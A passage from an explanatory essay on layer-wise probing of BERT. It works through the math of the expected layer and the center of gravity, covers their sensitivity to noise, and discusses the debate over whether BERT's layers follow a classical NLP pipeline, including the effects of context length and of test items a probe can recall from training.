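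The sums start at layer 1 because Tenney and colleagues wanted to measure the layers that add context. If the baseline were counted as a gain at layer 0, it would add nothing to the numerator, where it is multiplied by zero, but it would raise the denominator from 0.30 to 0.90. This would lower the expected layer from 1.47 to 0.49. The effect would be strongest for tasks like part of speech, where the word alone accounts for most of the score. The expected layer would then mostly reflect how easy the task is without context.

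The formula also leaves out the errors that the full probe still makes, which account for the remaining 0.10 in the example. No layer corrects these errors, so they have no layer number. Tenney and colleagues therefore describe the expected layer as approximately the layer at which the probe gets an example right, assuming it does so at layer 1 or higher.

They call the expected layer a pseudo-expectation because F1 is not an average over examples. If the score were accuracy on 1,000 examples, each correct answer would add 0.001. In F1, the amount a correct answer adds is not fixed. In the earlier F1 example, 72 of the probe's 90 "yes" answers were correct, and there were 100 true labels to find. Finding one more true label would raise the probe's F1 by 0.65 points, while withdrawing one false "yes" would raise it by 0.40.

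Scoring by accuracy would remove this problem, but the differential scores would still be net changes. If adding layer 2 corrects ten examples and spoils ten others, its differential score is zero, as if it had changed nothing. Differential scores can also be negative, unlike probabilities.

### The same number as an area

A second form of the equation makes it easier to see how the expected layer responds to the scores. The numerator can be rearranged by collecting the terms that contain each score. The score $S_\ell$ appears once multiplied by $\ell$, in $\ell\,\Delta_\ell$, and once multiplied by $-(\ell+1)$, in the term for the next layer. What remains is $-S_\ell$, except that the top score has no next layer and keeps its factor of $L$:

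$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \,(S_\ell - S_{\ell-1}) = L\,S_L - \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} S_\ell$$

The right-hand side does not change if every score is measured from the baseline, because subtracting $S_0$ from all of them takes $L\,S_0$ from both parts. Dividing by the total gain then gives

$$E = L - \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \frac{S_\ell - S_0}{S_L - S_0}$$

Each fraction is the share of the total gain that the probe has reached by layer $\ell$. In the example, the shares at layers 1, 2 and 3 are 0.67, 0.87 and 1.00. They add up to 2.53, and 4 − 2.53 is again 1.47.

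When the share of the gain is plotted against layer, each share is a bar one layer wide. The sum of the shares is the area under this stepped score curve, and the expected layer is the area above it, up to the curve's final level. A curve that rises steeply at the start has little area above it, so the expected layer is low. If the whole gain comes at the last layer, there is no area under the curve and the expected layer is $L$.

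The final score, $S_L$, is in the denominator of every fraction, so an error in it rescales all the bars, whereas an error in $S_2$ changes one.

### What happens when the score falls

Tenney and colleagues saw scores drop when they added layers, particularly the last one or two. In principle this should never happen, because the probe could learn a weight close to zero for the new layer and match its previous score. Their explanation is that a new layer can add distracting features that make the probe overfit, meaning that it learns patterns that hold only in its training data. Niu and colleagues reply that the scores must then reflect both what the vectors contain and how well the probe generalizes, and that these are hard to separate. A similar drop occurred with the speech encoders, where the best single layer sometimes beat the mix of all layers.

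The table shows how a fall in the score affects the expected layer. The first row repeats the example, and the second differs only in the last score.

| Cumulative scores, layers 0 to 4 | Total gain | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.80, 0.86, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.47 |
| 0.60, 0.80, 0.86, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.28 | 1.29 |
| 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.91, 0.90 | 0.02 | 0 |

A drop at layer 4 lowers the expected layer. Nothing has changed in the lower layers, but the total gain is smaller, so the early gains make up a larger share of it. By layer 3, the encoder has made 107% of the total gain. A researcher who saw only the two expected layers might conclude that the encoder in the second row solves the task earlier.

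The third row gives an expected layer of 0, although an average over layers 1 to 4 should lie between 1 and 4. The scores rise by three points and then fall by one, an unremarkable pattern that might occur on a task where the word alone is nearly enough. If the last score were 0.91, the expected layer would be 1.33, and if it were 0.89, the expected layer would be −4. At 0.88, the total gain is zero and the expected layer is undefined. The expected layer can also be greater than $L$ if the intermediate scores fall far enough below the baseline.

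Replacing each score with the highest one so far would keep the result within range, restoring 1.47 in the second row and giving 1.33 in the third. But this would only hide the problem, because every lucky run would count as a permanent gain.

Some later metrics weight the layer numbers by the scores themselves, without subtracting a baseline, so the average always stays within the range of the layers. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trains a probe on each layer separately and uses its accuracy as the weight. Fayyaz and colleagues do the same with a score that measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the vectors. However, such an average varies little. The scores in the table give 2.17, 2.16 and 2.01, all close to the midpoint of 2, because even a layer that adds nothing has a high accuracy and therefore a large weight.

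### How much noise the number can carry

The neural network in the probe starts from random values, so training the same probe again with a different random seed gives a slightly different score. Suppose each cumulative score has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and write $G$ for the total gain. For small errors, the standard deviation of the expected layer is then about

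$$\frac{\sigma}{G}\sqrt{(L-E)^2 + (L-1) + (E-1)^2}$$

where the three terms come from the top score, the scores in between and the baseline. With an error of half a point ($\sigma = 0.005$), the expected layer in the first row of the table is uncertain by only 0.05 of a layer. In the third row, the same error makes it uncertain by about 1.1 layers, and even that is a rough figure, because the approximation is poor when the gain is so small.

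The uncertainty in the expected layer also depends on the number of layers. For a 24-layer encoder with a total gain of ten points and an expected layer of 8, an error of half a point in each score produces an uncertainty of about 0.9 layers. One run per task would then be poor evidence for the order of two tasks whose expected layers differ by one. Such errors affect the proto-role tasks more than most, because context adds little to their scores.

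For these reasons, an expected layer should come with the total gain and the full curve of cumulative scores, which shows any late drops. It should also come with a measure of spread, which requires training the whole series of probes several times and calculating the expected layer for each run. *Derivational Probing* does most of this. It trains every probe with five random seeds, plots the overall score at each layer, and gives the mean and standard deviation of each expected layer. Repeated runs don't capture the error that comes from the choice of test examples, because they all use the same ones.

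### Measuring concentration

Neither average shows whether the weights or gains are bunched together or spread out. Tenney and colleagues measured this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They compared the values for each task with a uniform distribution, in which all layers count equally. For shares $p_\ell$ over $n$ layers, the measure is

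$$K(p) = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log \frac{p_\ell}{1/n} = \log n - H(p)$$

where $H(p) = -\sum_\ell p_\ell \log p_\ell$ is the entropy, which is largest when the shares are equal. With natural logarithms and 25 layers, $K$ runs from 0 for equal weights to 3.22 when one layer has all the weight. The maximum depends on the number of layers (it is 2.56 for the 13 layers of BERT-base), so values from encoders of different depths are not directly comparable.

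$K$ helps interpret a center of gravity of 12, which is ambiguous on its own. If $K$ is close to 0, the weights are nearly equal, and if it is close to 3.22, nearly all the weight is on layer 12. But $K$ ignores the order of the layers. Splitting the weight equally between layers 11 and 13 gives a $K$ of 2.53 and a center of gravity of 12, and so does splitting it equally between layers 1 and 23. Only a plot of the weights can distinguish these two cases.

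When $K$ describes mixing weights, it has the same weaknesses as the weights. For example, moving half of a layer's weight to an identical neighbour lowers $K$ without changing the mix. Differential scores are negative at layers where the probe's score fell, and negative numbers have no logarithm, so a researcher has to decide how to handle those layers before calculating $K$.

*A Matter of Framing* uses KL divergence to compare tasks. It treats the mixing weights for a task such as semantic role labeling as a probability distribution and measures how far they are from the weights for simpler tasks, such as labeling dependencies. Two tasks with the same center of gravity can be far apart on this measure if their weights are on different layers.

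### Why the two averages can disagree

Training adjusts the mixing weights to fit the training data, so the center of gravity shows which layers a probe draws on when it has access to all of them. The expected layer is calculated from scores on held-out data and shows how far up the encoder those scores improve, which can be very far from the center of gravity.

If 90% of the gain on a task comes at layer 1 of a 12-layer encoder and the other 10% at layer 9, the expected layer is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. The center of gravity can still be close to 9. If the vectors at layer 9 retain the information from layer 1, a probe with access to every layer can put nearly all its weight on layer 9, which works for all the examples, even though layer 1 is enough for most of them. Tenney and colleagues observed this pattern in BERT, where the largest weights tended to be on or just after the highest layer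 that still improved the score.

Of the two measures, the expected layer comes closer to measuring where a task is solved. However, it measures only where this probe can predict the label, which may not be where the encoder computes it.

The expected layer is also an average over a particular test set. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) show in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* that one task can have a higher expected layer than another overall, yet a lower one in every group of comparable examples. This can happen when the two test sets contain different proportions of easy and hard examples.

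## The order of tasks found in BERT and the statistical case against it

Tenney and colleagues applied both calculations to the 24-layer BERT-large in 2019. The table shows their results, with the tasks in the order they list them. The F1 scores come from development data, held-out examples that researchers use while building a system.

| Task | F1, layer 0 only | F1, all layers | Gain | Expected layer | Center of gravity |
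|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.5 | 96.7 | 8.2 | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | 73.6 | 87.0 | 13.4 | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Dependencies | 85.6 | 95.5 | 9.9 | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Entities | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Semantic roles | 81.3 | 91.4 | 10.1 | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Coreference | 80.5 | 91.9 | 11.4 | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 77.7 | 83.7 | 6.0 | 9.93 | 12.72 |
| Relations | 60.7 | 84.2 | 23.5 | 9.40 | 12.83 |

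The layer 0 scores on five of the tasks are about five points higher than in the first edge-probing study, so the gains can be compared only within this table.

Tenney and colleagues described a progression from part of speech to constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The expected layers of these five tasks rise in that order. The centers of gravity do too, except that the center for dependencies is 0.12 layers higher than the center for semantic roles.

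The stated order misplaces entities. The abstract of the published paper and the conference poster by Tenney and colleagues both put entity recognition after parsing and before semantic roles. But entities fall between constituents and dependencies, the two tasks that make up parsing, in both expected layer (4.64) and center of gravity. Another version of the abstract, on Google's research website, leaves entities out of the sequence.

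Entities and dependencies are only about one layer apart, which may be too little to establish which comes first. If each cumulative score had a random error of half a point, the expected layer would be uncertain by about 1.8 layers for entities and 1.0 for dependencies. With an error of a tenth of a point, the order would be fairly secure. Coreference, proto-roles and relations are within about half a layer of each other, so their order means little. The clearest division in the table is between these three tasks, with expected layers of 9.4 or above, and the other five, at 6.5 or below.

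### Early gains and late weights

Every expected layer in the table is below 10, and every center of gravity is above 11. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20.

Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts. In "Mary pushed John", a probe can guess that Mary is the agent as soon as the vector for "Mary" encodes that a verb comes next. The same guess works for a large share of English sentences, so the score rises steeply in the lowest layers. Harder examples may need much higher layers, and a probe with access to all the layers tends to put its weight there.

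If shortcuts produce most of the gain, a low expected layer mainly reflects how early the shortcuts become available. For example, many entities needed only layer 1, but the score kept improving slowly after that. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the later gains may come from finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to a place or an organization.

They also found that syntactic tasks were easier to localize than semantic ones. For relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were nearly equal, and the score improved gradually across nearly all the layers. Such weights pull the center of gravity towards 12. This explains why these two tasks have lower centers of gravity than constituents, even though their expected layers are more than five higher. The paper left open whether BERT represents semantic information poorly or whether meaning is inherently harder to localize.

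The spread of relations and proto-roles across layers may also be partly due to their training sets, which are by far the smallest of the eight tasks. With so few examples, there is less evidence for weighting one layer over another, and the probe's weights may stay close to equal. Smaller datasets usually have smaller test sets too, which make scores noisier, and this noise can make gains look scattered over many layers. The spread of these two tasks is therefore weak evidence about meaning in general.

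### The smaller model

Tenney and colleagues observed the same general order in the 12-layer BERT-base. They described a stretching effect, in which the information for a task is concentrated at about the same relative depth in both models. For example, if the weights for a task peaked at layer 7 of 12, they would peak at about layer 14 of 24.

Slobodkin and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT-base with seven of the tasks, leaving out part of speech. They confirmed the 2019 measurements but rejected the conclusion that BERT runs a pipeline, because the order of the tasks can depend on how far apart the relevant words are in the test examples.

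*Derivational Probing* supports a related order within syntax. In both sizes of BERT, smaller structures such as subject and object phrases had lower expected layers than the structure that joins them into a sentence. BERT-large has twice as many layers as BERT-base, so the expected layers should have roughly doubled if both models solved the task at the same relative depth, but they were only slightly higher. The stretching effect may therefore hold for mixing weights but not for expected layers, or it may depend on the type of probe.

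### Two sentences, layer by layer

An average over thousands of examples doesn't show what happens in any one sentence. Tenney and colleagues therefore took sentences from OntoNotes, which has labels for five of the tasks, and compared the predictions of the cumulative probes at each layer of BERT-base. Most sentences are uninformative because a word like "the" gets the same tag at every layer, so they used a heuristic to find ambiguous sentences and showed a selection.

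One of these begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". Here "smoked" is slang for "beat badly", and "toronto" is a baseball team. The entity probes initially classified "toronto" as a city or country. According to the poster by Tenney and colleagues, the semantic-role probes settled by layer 2 or 3 on the label for the thing affected by the action. The entity label then changed from place to organization between layers 3 and 7. This reverses the order of the classical pipeline, where entity recognition comes before semantic roles.

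The other sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview that was critical". At first, the probes labelled "today" as a common noun, a date and an indication of when the event happened. The part of speech changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity type changed from date to organization in layers 4 and 5. From layers 6 to 9, the role probes shifted towards the agent label. The later labels fit a reading in which "China Today" is the name of a broadcaster. The first reading is also good English, especially without capital letters, so the change isn't obviously a correction.

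In this second sentence, the part-of-speech label changes first, then the entity type, then the role, which matches the pipeline order. Only the "toronto" sentence shows a lower-level label changing after a higher-level one has settled.

Tenney and colleagues interpret the "toronto" example to mean that BERT revised the entity type because it had determined the role. The order of the changes is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show that one caused the other. Each prediction comes from a separately trained probe, and labels such as "city" are not passed between BERT's layers. Both predictions could depend on the words "playoffs" and "hits", with the entity probe needing more layers to use them. Testing the explanation would require an experiment that alters the role information inside the model. The examples are also selected ambiguous sentences, so they can't show how often such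 revisions happen in ordinary text.

Niu and colleagues describe a history that makes the revisions less surprising. Early machine translation researchers distinguished word-level, syntactic and semantic stages, but tried to carry as much ambiguity as possible from one stage to the next. The stricter pipeline became popular only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and its defenders soon began to describe it as a convenient abstraction. A language model that keeps several possible readings for a few layers would resemble the older approach.

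### The best layers for ten sentence-level tasks

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah reached a similar conclusion about BERT in 2019 with a different method. They used SentEval, a set of ten tasks in which the label describes a whole sentence, and trained a separate probe on each layer of BERT-base. They concluded that surface information is at the bottom of the model, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. The table shows the best layer that Niu and colleagues reported for each task.

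| Task | What the probe predicts | Type | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | How long the sentence is | surface | 3 |
| Word content | Which word from a fixed list it contains | surface | 4 |
| Tree depth | How many levels its parse tree has | syntactic | 6 |
| Top constituents | Which phrases it consists of at the top level | syntactic | 7 |
| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | syntactic | 9 |
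| Tense | The tense of the main verb | semantic | 9 |
| Subject number | Whether the subject is singular or plural | semantic | 6 |
| Object number | Whether the object is singular or plural | semantic | 7 |
| Odd man out | Whether another word has replaced a noun or verb | semantic | 12 |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | semantic | 9 |

The two surface tasks clearly come first. The syntactic and semantic tasks overlap, with all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones scoring highest somewhere in layers 6 to 9. Differences between layers can also be tiny. On tense, scores vary by at most 0.3 percentage points across layers 6 to 11.

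Niu and colleagues measured the trend with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares the tasks two at a time. It is 1 if every pair is in the expected order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and near 0 if there is no trend. Tau was 0.596 for all ten tasks but 0.269 without the two surface tasks. The semantic task has a higher best layer than the syntactic task in eight of the 15 possible syntactic-semantic pairs, a lower one in three and the same one in four. When Niu and colleagues gave every task a different layer, using the assignment with the best combined accuracy, the count was eight to seven and tau was 0.049.

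The result depends heavily on which tasks count as semantic. In a footnote, Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense, subject number and object number are arguably matters of syntax or word form. Moving these three to the syntactic group raises tau for the eight tasks from 0.269 to 0.60, or from 0.049 to 0.55 with a different layer for each task. But only two semantic tasks then remain, and 3 of the 28 ways to pick two tasks from the eight would give a result this strong, so it could be due to chance. The data are too limited to confirm or reject the three-level picture.

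### The 2019 order as a correlation

Niu and colleagues then tested the results of Tenney and colleagues by giving each of the eight tasks a position in the pipeline and calculating Pearson's correlation, $r$, between the positions and several measures. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship.

| Measure | $r$ with pipeline order | p-value |
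|---|---|---|
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Center of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Concentration of the gains | −0.869 | 0.005 |

The concentration is the KL divergence of the differential scores from a uniform distribution. The negative correlation means the gains are spread more evenly for tasks later in the pipeline.

The correlation for the center of gravity is weak because of proto-roles and relations, two tasks that had no place in the classical pipeline. Niu and colleagues evidently put these two last, since numbering the tasks from 1 to 8 in the order of the first table reproduces the figure of 0.319. They are also the two tasks with nearly equal mixing weights. For the other six tasks, the correlation is 0.87 for the center of gravity and 0.90 for the expected layer, which is consistent with the claim by Tenney and colleagues that both measures show the same trend.

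The two measures therefore agree fairly well on the tasks that the pipeline contained. For the center of gravity, though, the agreement comes mostly from the extremes. Part of speech is clearly lowest and coreference clearly highest, while the four tasks between them lie within 0.7 of a layer of one another.

### Parallel stripes or successive stages

The strong correlation with concentration matters more because it suggests another explanation for the 2019 order. Niu and colleagues argue that the results fit equally well with the idea that surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, and that the semantic information is spread more evenly.

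They point out that the largest gain for every task comes in the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it comes at layer 1. Even coreference, with an expected layer of 9.47, gains most in these early layers, so its high average must come from many smaller gains in later layers.

A difference in spread can look like a difference in order. Suppose two tasks each gain more at layer 1 of a 24-layer model than at any other layer, and the rest of the gain is spread evenly over layers 2 to 24, which average 13. If 60% of the first task's gain comes at layer 1, its expected layer is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 13 = 5.8. If only 30% of the second task's gain comes there, its expected layer is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 13 = 9.4. These values are close to those for dependencies and relations in the 2019 table. Yet both tasks start improving at layer 1 and continue to layer 24, so one is not finished before the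 other begins.

Niu and colleagues call the expected layer a "layer torque". Torque is force multiplied by distance from a pivot, and the numerator of the expected layer similarly multiplies each gain by its layer number. A one-point gain at layer 20 therefore counts as much as a 20-point gain at layer 1, so small gains near the top can move a task a long way up the order.

The early peaks are strong evidence against a pipeline of separate stages, in which coreference would hardly improve until the parsing tasks had levelled off. They are less of a problem for the weaker claim that more of the improvement on coreference comes late, which both explanations accept. Defenders of the pipeline can also reply that the early gains come from shortcuts, and that the model processes hard examples in order in higher layers. The overall scores can't settle this because they mix easy and hard examples.

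Eight tasks are also too few to decide which correlation is stronger. The usual 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.67 to 0.99 for the expected layer and, ignoring the sign, from about 0.42 to 0.98 for concentration. Niu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the evidence for a pipeline is inconclusive. They also make the stronger claim that the three most semantic tasks cannot be localized at all. That claim fits proto-roles and relations better than coreference, whose center of gravity, 15.80, is further than any other task's from the value equal weights would give.

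### Is it a mistake to average layer numbers?

Niu and colleagues also call the expected layer a statistical fallacy because it averages layer numbers, which give only an order, like places in a race.

The objection to averaging layer numbers holds if a layer number stands for an amount of linguistic processing, because nothing guarantees that the step from layer 1 to layer 2 involves as much processing as the step from layer 20 to layer 21. But a layer number also counts the layers a vector has passed through, and a vector at layer 6 has passed through twice as many as a vector at layer 3. The expected layer can be read as the area above the score curve, which adds up the share of the gain still missing at each depth. This is a legitimate description of the curve, and it requires no assumption about how much processing each layer does.

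Using the expected layer only to rank the tasks avoids comparing distances between them. The ranking still resembles the pipeline, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between expected layer and pipeline order for the eight tasks. But ranking doesn't completely remove the problem, because each expected layer is an average that already depends on the spacing of the layers.

Suppose task A makes its whole gain at layer 4, while task B makes 75% of its gain at layer 1 and 25% at layer 11. Their expected layers are 4 and 3.5, so B seems to come earlier. If every step above layer 4 counted double, layer 11 would become position 18, and B's expected layer would rise to 5.25. A's would stay at 4, so A would come first.

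A reversal like this is possible only if the two score curves cross. If one task has reached a larger share of its total gain than the other at every layer, its average layer is lower however the layers are spaced. Checking the 2019 results for a crossing would require the score at every layer, but according to Niu and colleagues, the 2019 paper shows the gains only as unlabelled histograms.

They therefore read the ranks of the gains off the histograms. For each task, they ranked the 24 layers from largest gain to smallest and used Kendall's tau to compare that ranking with the order of the layers. A tau of 1 would mean that the gains shrink steadily with depth. The values were:

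| Task | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Entities | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relations | 0.261 |

These values require no assumption about spacing and still correlate with the pipeline order at −0.793 (p = 0.02), so the general trend doesn't depend on averaging ordinal numbers. The exact sequence is less certain, because this measure places coreference shallower than constituents, even though coreference has the highest expected layer of the tasks in the classical pipeline. But the measure ignores the size of the gains, so noise could determine much of the ranking in the upper layers, where many gains are close to zero.

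Another of their criticisms seems to be mistaken. Niu and colleagues write that the differential scores are learned and are "not the actual inter-layer deltas of F1 performance". However, the 2019 definition subtracts each cumulative probe's score from the next one's, and Niu and colleagues give the same formula earlier in their paper. The poster by Tenney and colleagues also describes the plotted values as relative improvements in F1. The probe does learn its mixing weights, but it doesn't learn these differences. The concern about randomness in the differential scores is still valid.

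### A probe that weights layers and words

Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc to measure that randomness. Unlike the 2019 probe, it calculates new weights for each sentence, over both the words and the layers.

GridLoc applies attention pooling twice. At each layer, a small recurrent network goes through the vectors of the sentence and scores every token, and the probe pools the tokens into one vector for the layer. It then pools the layers:

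$$\alpha^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w \cdot \mathrm{RNN}(h_1^{\ell}, \ldots, h_T^{\ell})\big), \qquad v^{\ell} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i^{\ell}\, h_i^{\ell}$$

$$\beta_{\ell} = \frac{\exp(u \cdot v^{\ell})}{\sum_{k} \exp(u \cdot v^{k})}, \qquad v = \sum_{\ell} \beta_{\ell}\, v^{\ell}$$

Here, $\alpha_i^{\ell}$ is the weight of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, $\beta_{\ell}$ is the weight of that layer, and $w$ and $u$ are learned vectors. A small neural network predicts the label from $v$.

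Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on BERT-base for the ten SentEval tasks, using 20 random seeds. They recorded the weights after each of 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, which gave 600 measurements per task. Kendall's tau between a task's top layer and its type (surface, syntactic or semantic) was 0.503. Without the two surface tasks, it fell to 0.134.

The preferred layer varied considerably across test sentences and seeds. Its standard deviation across sentences was at least one layer for six of the ten tasks and reached 2.36 layers for tense. For bigram shift, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another, and only the first seed produced a group of sentences that relied most on layer 12. In one run on the odd-man-out task, the average weights did not settle until about epoch 15.

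This is good evidence that a single run can be misleading about where a task belongs, but weaker evidence against the order of tasks found in 2019. The 600 measurements make the results for these ten tasks more stable, but they don't add any tasks, and they include early epochs, when the weights may still have been changing. The correlation also relies on the same disputed classification of tense and number as semantic. None of the SentEval tasks involves identifying semantic roles or what a pronoun refers to, so GridLoc tests the three-level picture of Jawahar and colleagues more directly than it tests the edge-probing results.

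Niu and colleagues prefer attention weights to performance because, they argue, the weights are not themselves the training objective, which protects them from overfitting. But training still adjusts the weights to improve the classifier's predictions, so they can reflect accidents of the training data. Attention weights also share the other weaknesses of mixing weights.

### Differences within one task

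The token weights were much more stable than the layer weights. In nearly every sentence, GridLoc gave the most weight to the same token at all layers, and that token made linguistic sense for the task. For tense it was the verb or an ending such as "-ed", for subject number it was the subject noun, and for coordination inversion it was the conjunction.

Tree depth was the exception, because the probe gave weight to different kinds of words at different layers. Prepositions got the most weight at layer 3.19 on average, verbs at 5.03 and nouns at 7.33. Niu and colleagues say they don't know how this relates to tree depth. They argue that it still counts against the pipeline, because part of speech is a single level of the pipeline, yet words that differ only in part of speech are associated with layers about four apart.

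An experiment without a trained probe found differences of a similar size. In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) hid 55,590 tokens, one at a time, in a collection of English web reviews. They took the vector at the blank from each layer of BERT-base and fed it to the model's word-prediction step. They checked whether the predicted word was the original, and whether it at least had the same part of speech.

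The expected layer was 3.68 for matching the part of speech and 5.22 for matching the exact word. In one of Aoyama and Schneider's examples, the word "garage" was hidden in "they fixed my garage doors". At layer 3, the top predictions included "own" and "new", which fit after "my" but are adjectives. By layer 12, they were mostly nouns that go with "doors", such as "car", "garage" and "apartment". Aoyama and Schneider concluded that their results support the earlier probing studies, with syntactic information concentrated in the lower layers and semantic information more widely spread.

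The averages hide large differences between kinds of words. For a match in part of speech, the expected layer was 1.80 for particles, 2.16 for determiners such as "the", 3.98 for nouns and 6.68 for proper nouns. This range of almost five layers within one task is about three times the gap between the two tasks. The expected layer for predicting the exact pronoun also varied, from 6.34 for subject forms such as "he" to 8.19 for object forms such as "him".

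These numbers are not directly comparable with those from edge probing, because predicting a hidden word is different from labelling a visible one. Aoyama and Schneider also note that BERT's training prepares only the final layer for word prediction. A lower layer may contain the right information in a form that the prediction step cannot use. Even so, for the same model and task, a test set with many proper nouns would give part of speech a much higher expected layer than one with many determiners.

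## Experiments that change the test data

If the kinds of words in a test set can move part of speech up or down by several layers, the order of two tasks may depend on what their test sets contain. Slobodkin and colleagues measured this effect for context length, which they define as the minimum length of the span a model must process to make the prediction.

### How far apart the words are

In practice, context length is the number of tokens from the start of the first span to the end of the last. The edge between "ate" and "strawberry ice cream" covers four tokens, and the entity "Napoleon Bonaparte" covers two. In "Barack Obama is a former president; he lives in DC", the coreference pair covers eight, counting the semicolon. Context length varies within each task, but the typical length also differs between tasks, since an entity is a single name and a pronoun can be far from the name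 it refers to.

Slobodkin and colleagues trained each probe on all the training data, sorted the test examples into groups by context length, and calculated an expected layer for each group. They could then work out what the overall value would be for a different mix of lengths. Suppose group $c$ makes up a share $q_c$ of the test set, gains $G_c$ from context in total, and has an expected layer of $E_c$. If the score is accuracy, the overall expected layer is

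$$E = \frac{\sum_c q_c\, G_c\, E_c}{\sum_c q_c\, G_c}$$

A group therefore counts for more if it is large or if context helps it a lot. For F1, this is only approximately true.

In the invented example below, both tasks have an expected layer of 2 for short contexts and 8 for long ones. All the groups gain equally from context, so each task's overall expected layer depends only on the share of its examples in each group.

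| Task | Short contexts | Long contexts | Share of short examples | Overall expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 90% | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 30% | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 |

Task B seems to come 3.6 layers later, although the encoder handles the two tasks identically at each length. Combining the lengths can even reverse an order that holds at each one, an example of Simpson's paradox. If task B's values were 1.5 and 7.5, it would come earlier than task A at both lengths, but its overall value would be 5.7, still far above task A's 2.6. Giving both tasks equal numbers of short and long examples removes the problem and puts B earlier, at 4.5 against 5.0 for A.

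In the 2019 results for BERT-large, dependencies came roughly one layer after entities. Slobodkin and colleagues found that this order reverses when they compare examples with the same context length. To separate the effect of the task from that of context length, they used the natural direct effect, a measure from causal inference. It is the difference that would remain between two tasks if both had the same distribution of context lengths.

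Changing only the mix of lengths could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks, about 4% of the 5,040 possible orders. That is far too many for the 2019 order to be a fixed property of BERT, but the small percentage suggests that some pairs of tasks keep their order whatever the mix. As long as every length group gains from context, a task's overall value must lie between its lowest and highest group values, so two tasks whose ranges don't overlap can't change places. Some of the 196 rankings may need mixes of lengths that would be very unusual in ordinary text.

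One could argue against correcting for length, since referring back over a distance is part of what pronouns do, and a comparison restricted to nearby pairs leaves out much of what makes coreference hard. The uncorrected expected layer describes coreference as it occurs in the test set, while the corrected one shows whether coreference needs more layers than another task at the same distance. The claim that BERT processes kinds of linguistic information in a particular order needs the corrected comparison, because otherwise the order could just mean that information from distant words takes more layers to arrive.

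The distance between spans is also an imperfect measure of the context a prediction needs. For tasks with a single span, context length is the length of that span. "Met" in "The Met is closing soon" and "toronto" in the baseball sentence therefore both have a context length of one, although their labels depend on other words. Correcting for context length in these tasks may leave large differences in how much context the examples require.

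However, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, found that distance does affect probe accuracy. They trained probes on each layer of BERT-base to label dependencies, and tested them on pairs of words more than four positions apart. Probes trained on pairs at every distance reached up to 85% accuracy. Probes trained only on neighbouring words never exceeded 46% at any layer, and adding pairs two positions apart raised the maximum to 62%. Patterns that suffice for neighbouring words evidently don't carry over well to distant ones. Sentence length had much less effect. For part of speech, training only on short sentences usually lowered accuracy on long ones by one or two points. This supports Slobodkin and colleagues' choice to measure the distance between the relevant words rather than sentence length.

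### Test items a probe can answer from memory

A test set can also give misleading results if it repeats the training data. If "Google" always has the label "organization" in training, a probe can learn to output that label whenever the word appears. It will then label "Google" correctly in the test set without using any information from context.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra looked for such items in 17 edge-probing datasets covering ten tasks. They counted a test item as solvable by recall if its span, or pair of spans, appears in the training data with only one label. They removed these items from the test set and compared BERT-base with a random encoder, a network of the same design with untrained weights. The table shows their results with a one-hidden-layer probe on datasets from the original suite. The last two columns give accuracy on the remaining items, or F1 for proto-roles.

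| Task | Solvable by recall | Trained BERT, remaining items | Random BERT, remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 98.06% | 83.0 | 28.0 |
| Entities | 70.53% | 84.6 | 38.5 |
| Constituents | 45% | 70.6 | 49.0 |
| Dependencies | 37.98% | 80.6 | 42.4 |
| Coreference | 36.55% | 85.9 | 73.1 |
| Semantic roles | 32.07% | 80.3 | 51.1 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 5.2% | 82.0 | 63.7 |
| Relations | 3.35% | 65.0 | 26.0 |

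For coreference, 78% of the test labels are negative, so a probe can score well by nearly always predicting the negative label. The scores in the coreference row therefore come from a version of the test set with equal numbers of positive and negative labels.

The part-of-speech figure of 98% is hard to reconcile with the lexical baseline. A probe with access only to layer 0 could use the same recall strategy, yet Tenney and colleagues measured its F1 at about 88. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also tried guessing from the frequencies of each span's training labels. This should work for every span with only one label, but it solved just 65% of the part-of-speech items. The 98% may include words that have several labels in training, one of which is correct in the test. In any case, the filter leaves only about 4,100 of the 212,121 test items.

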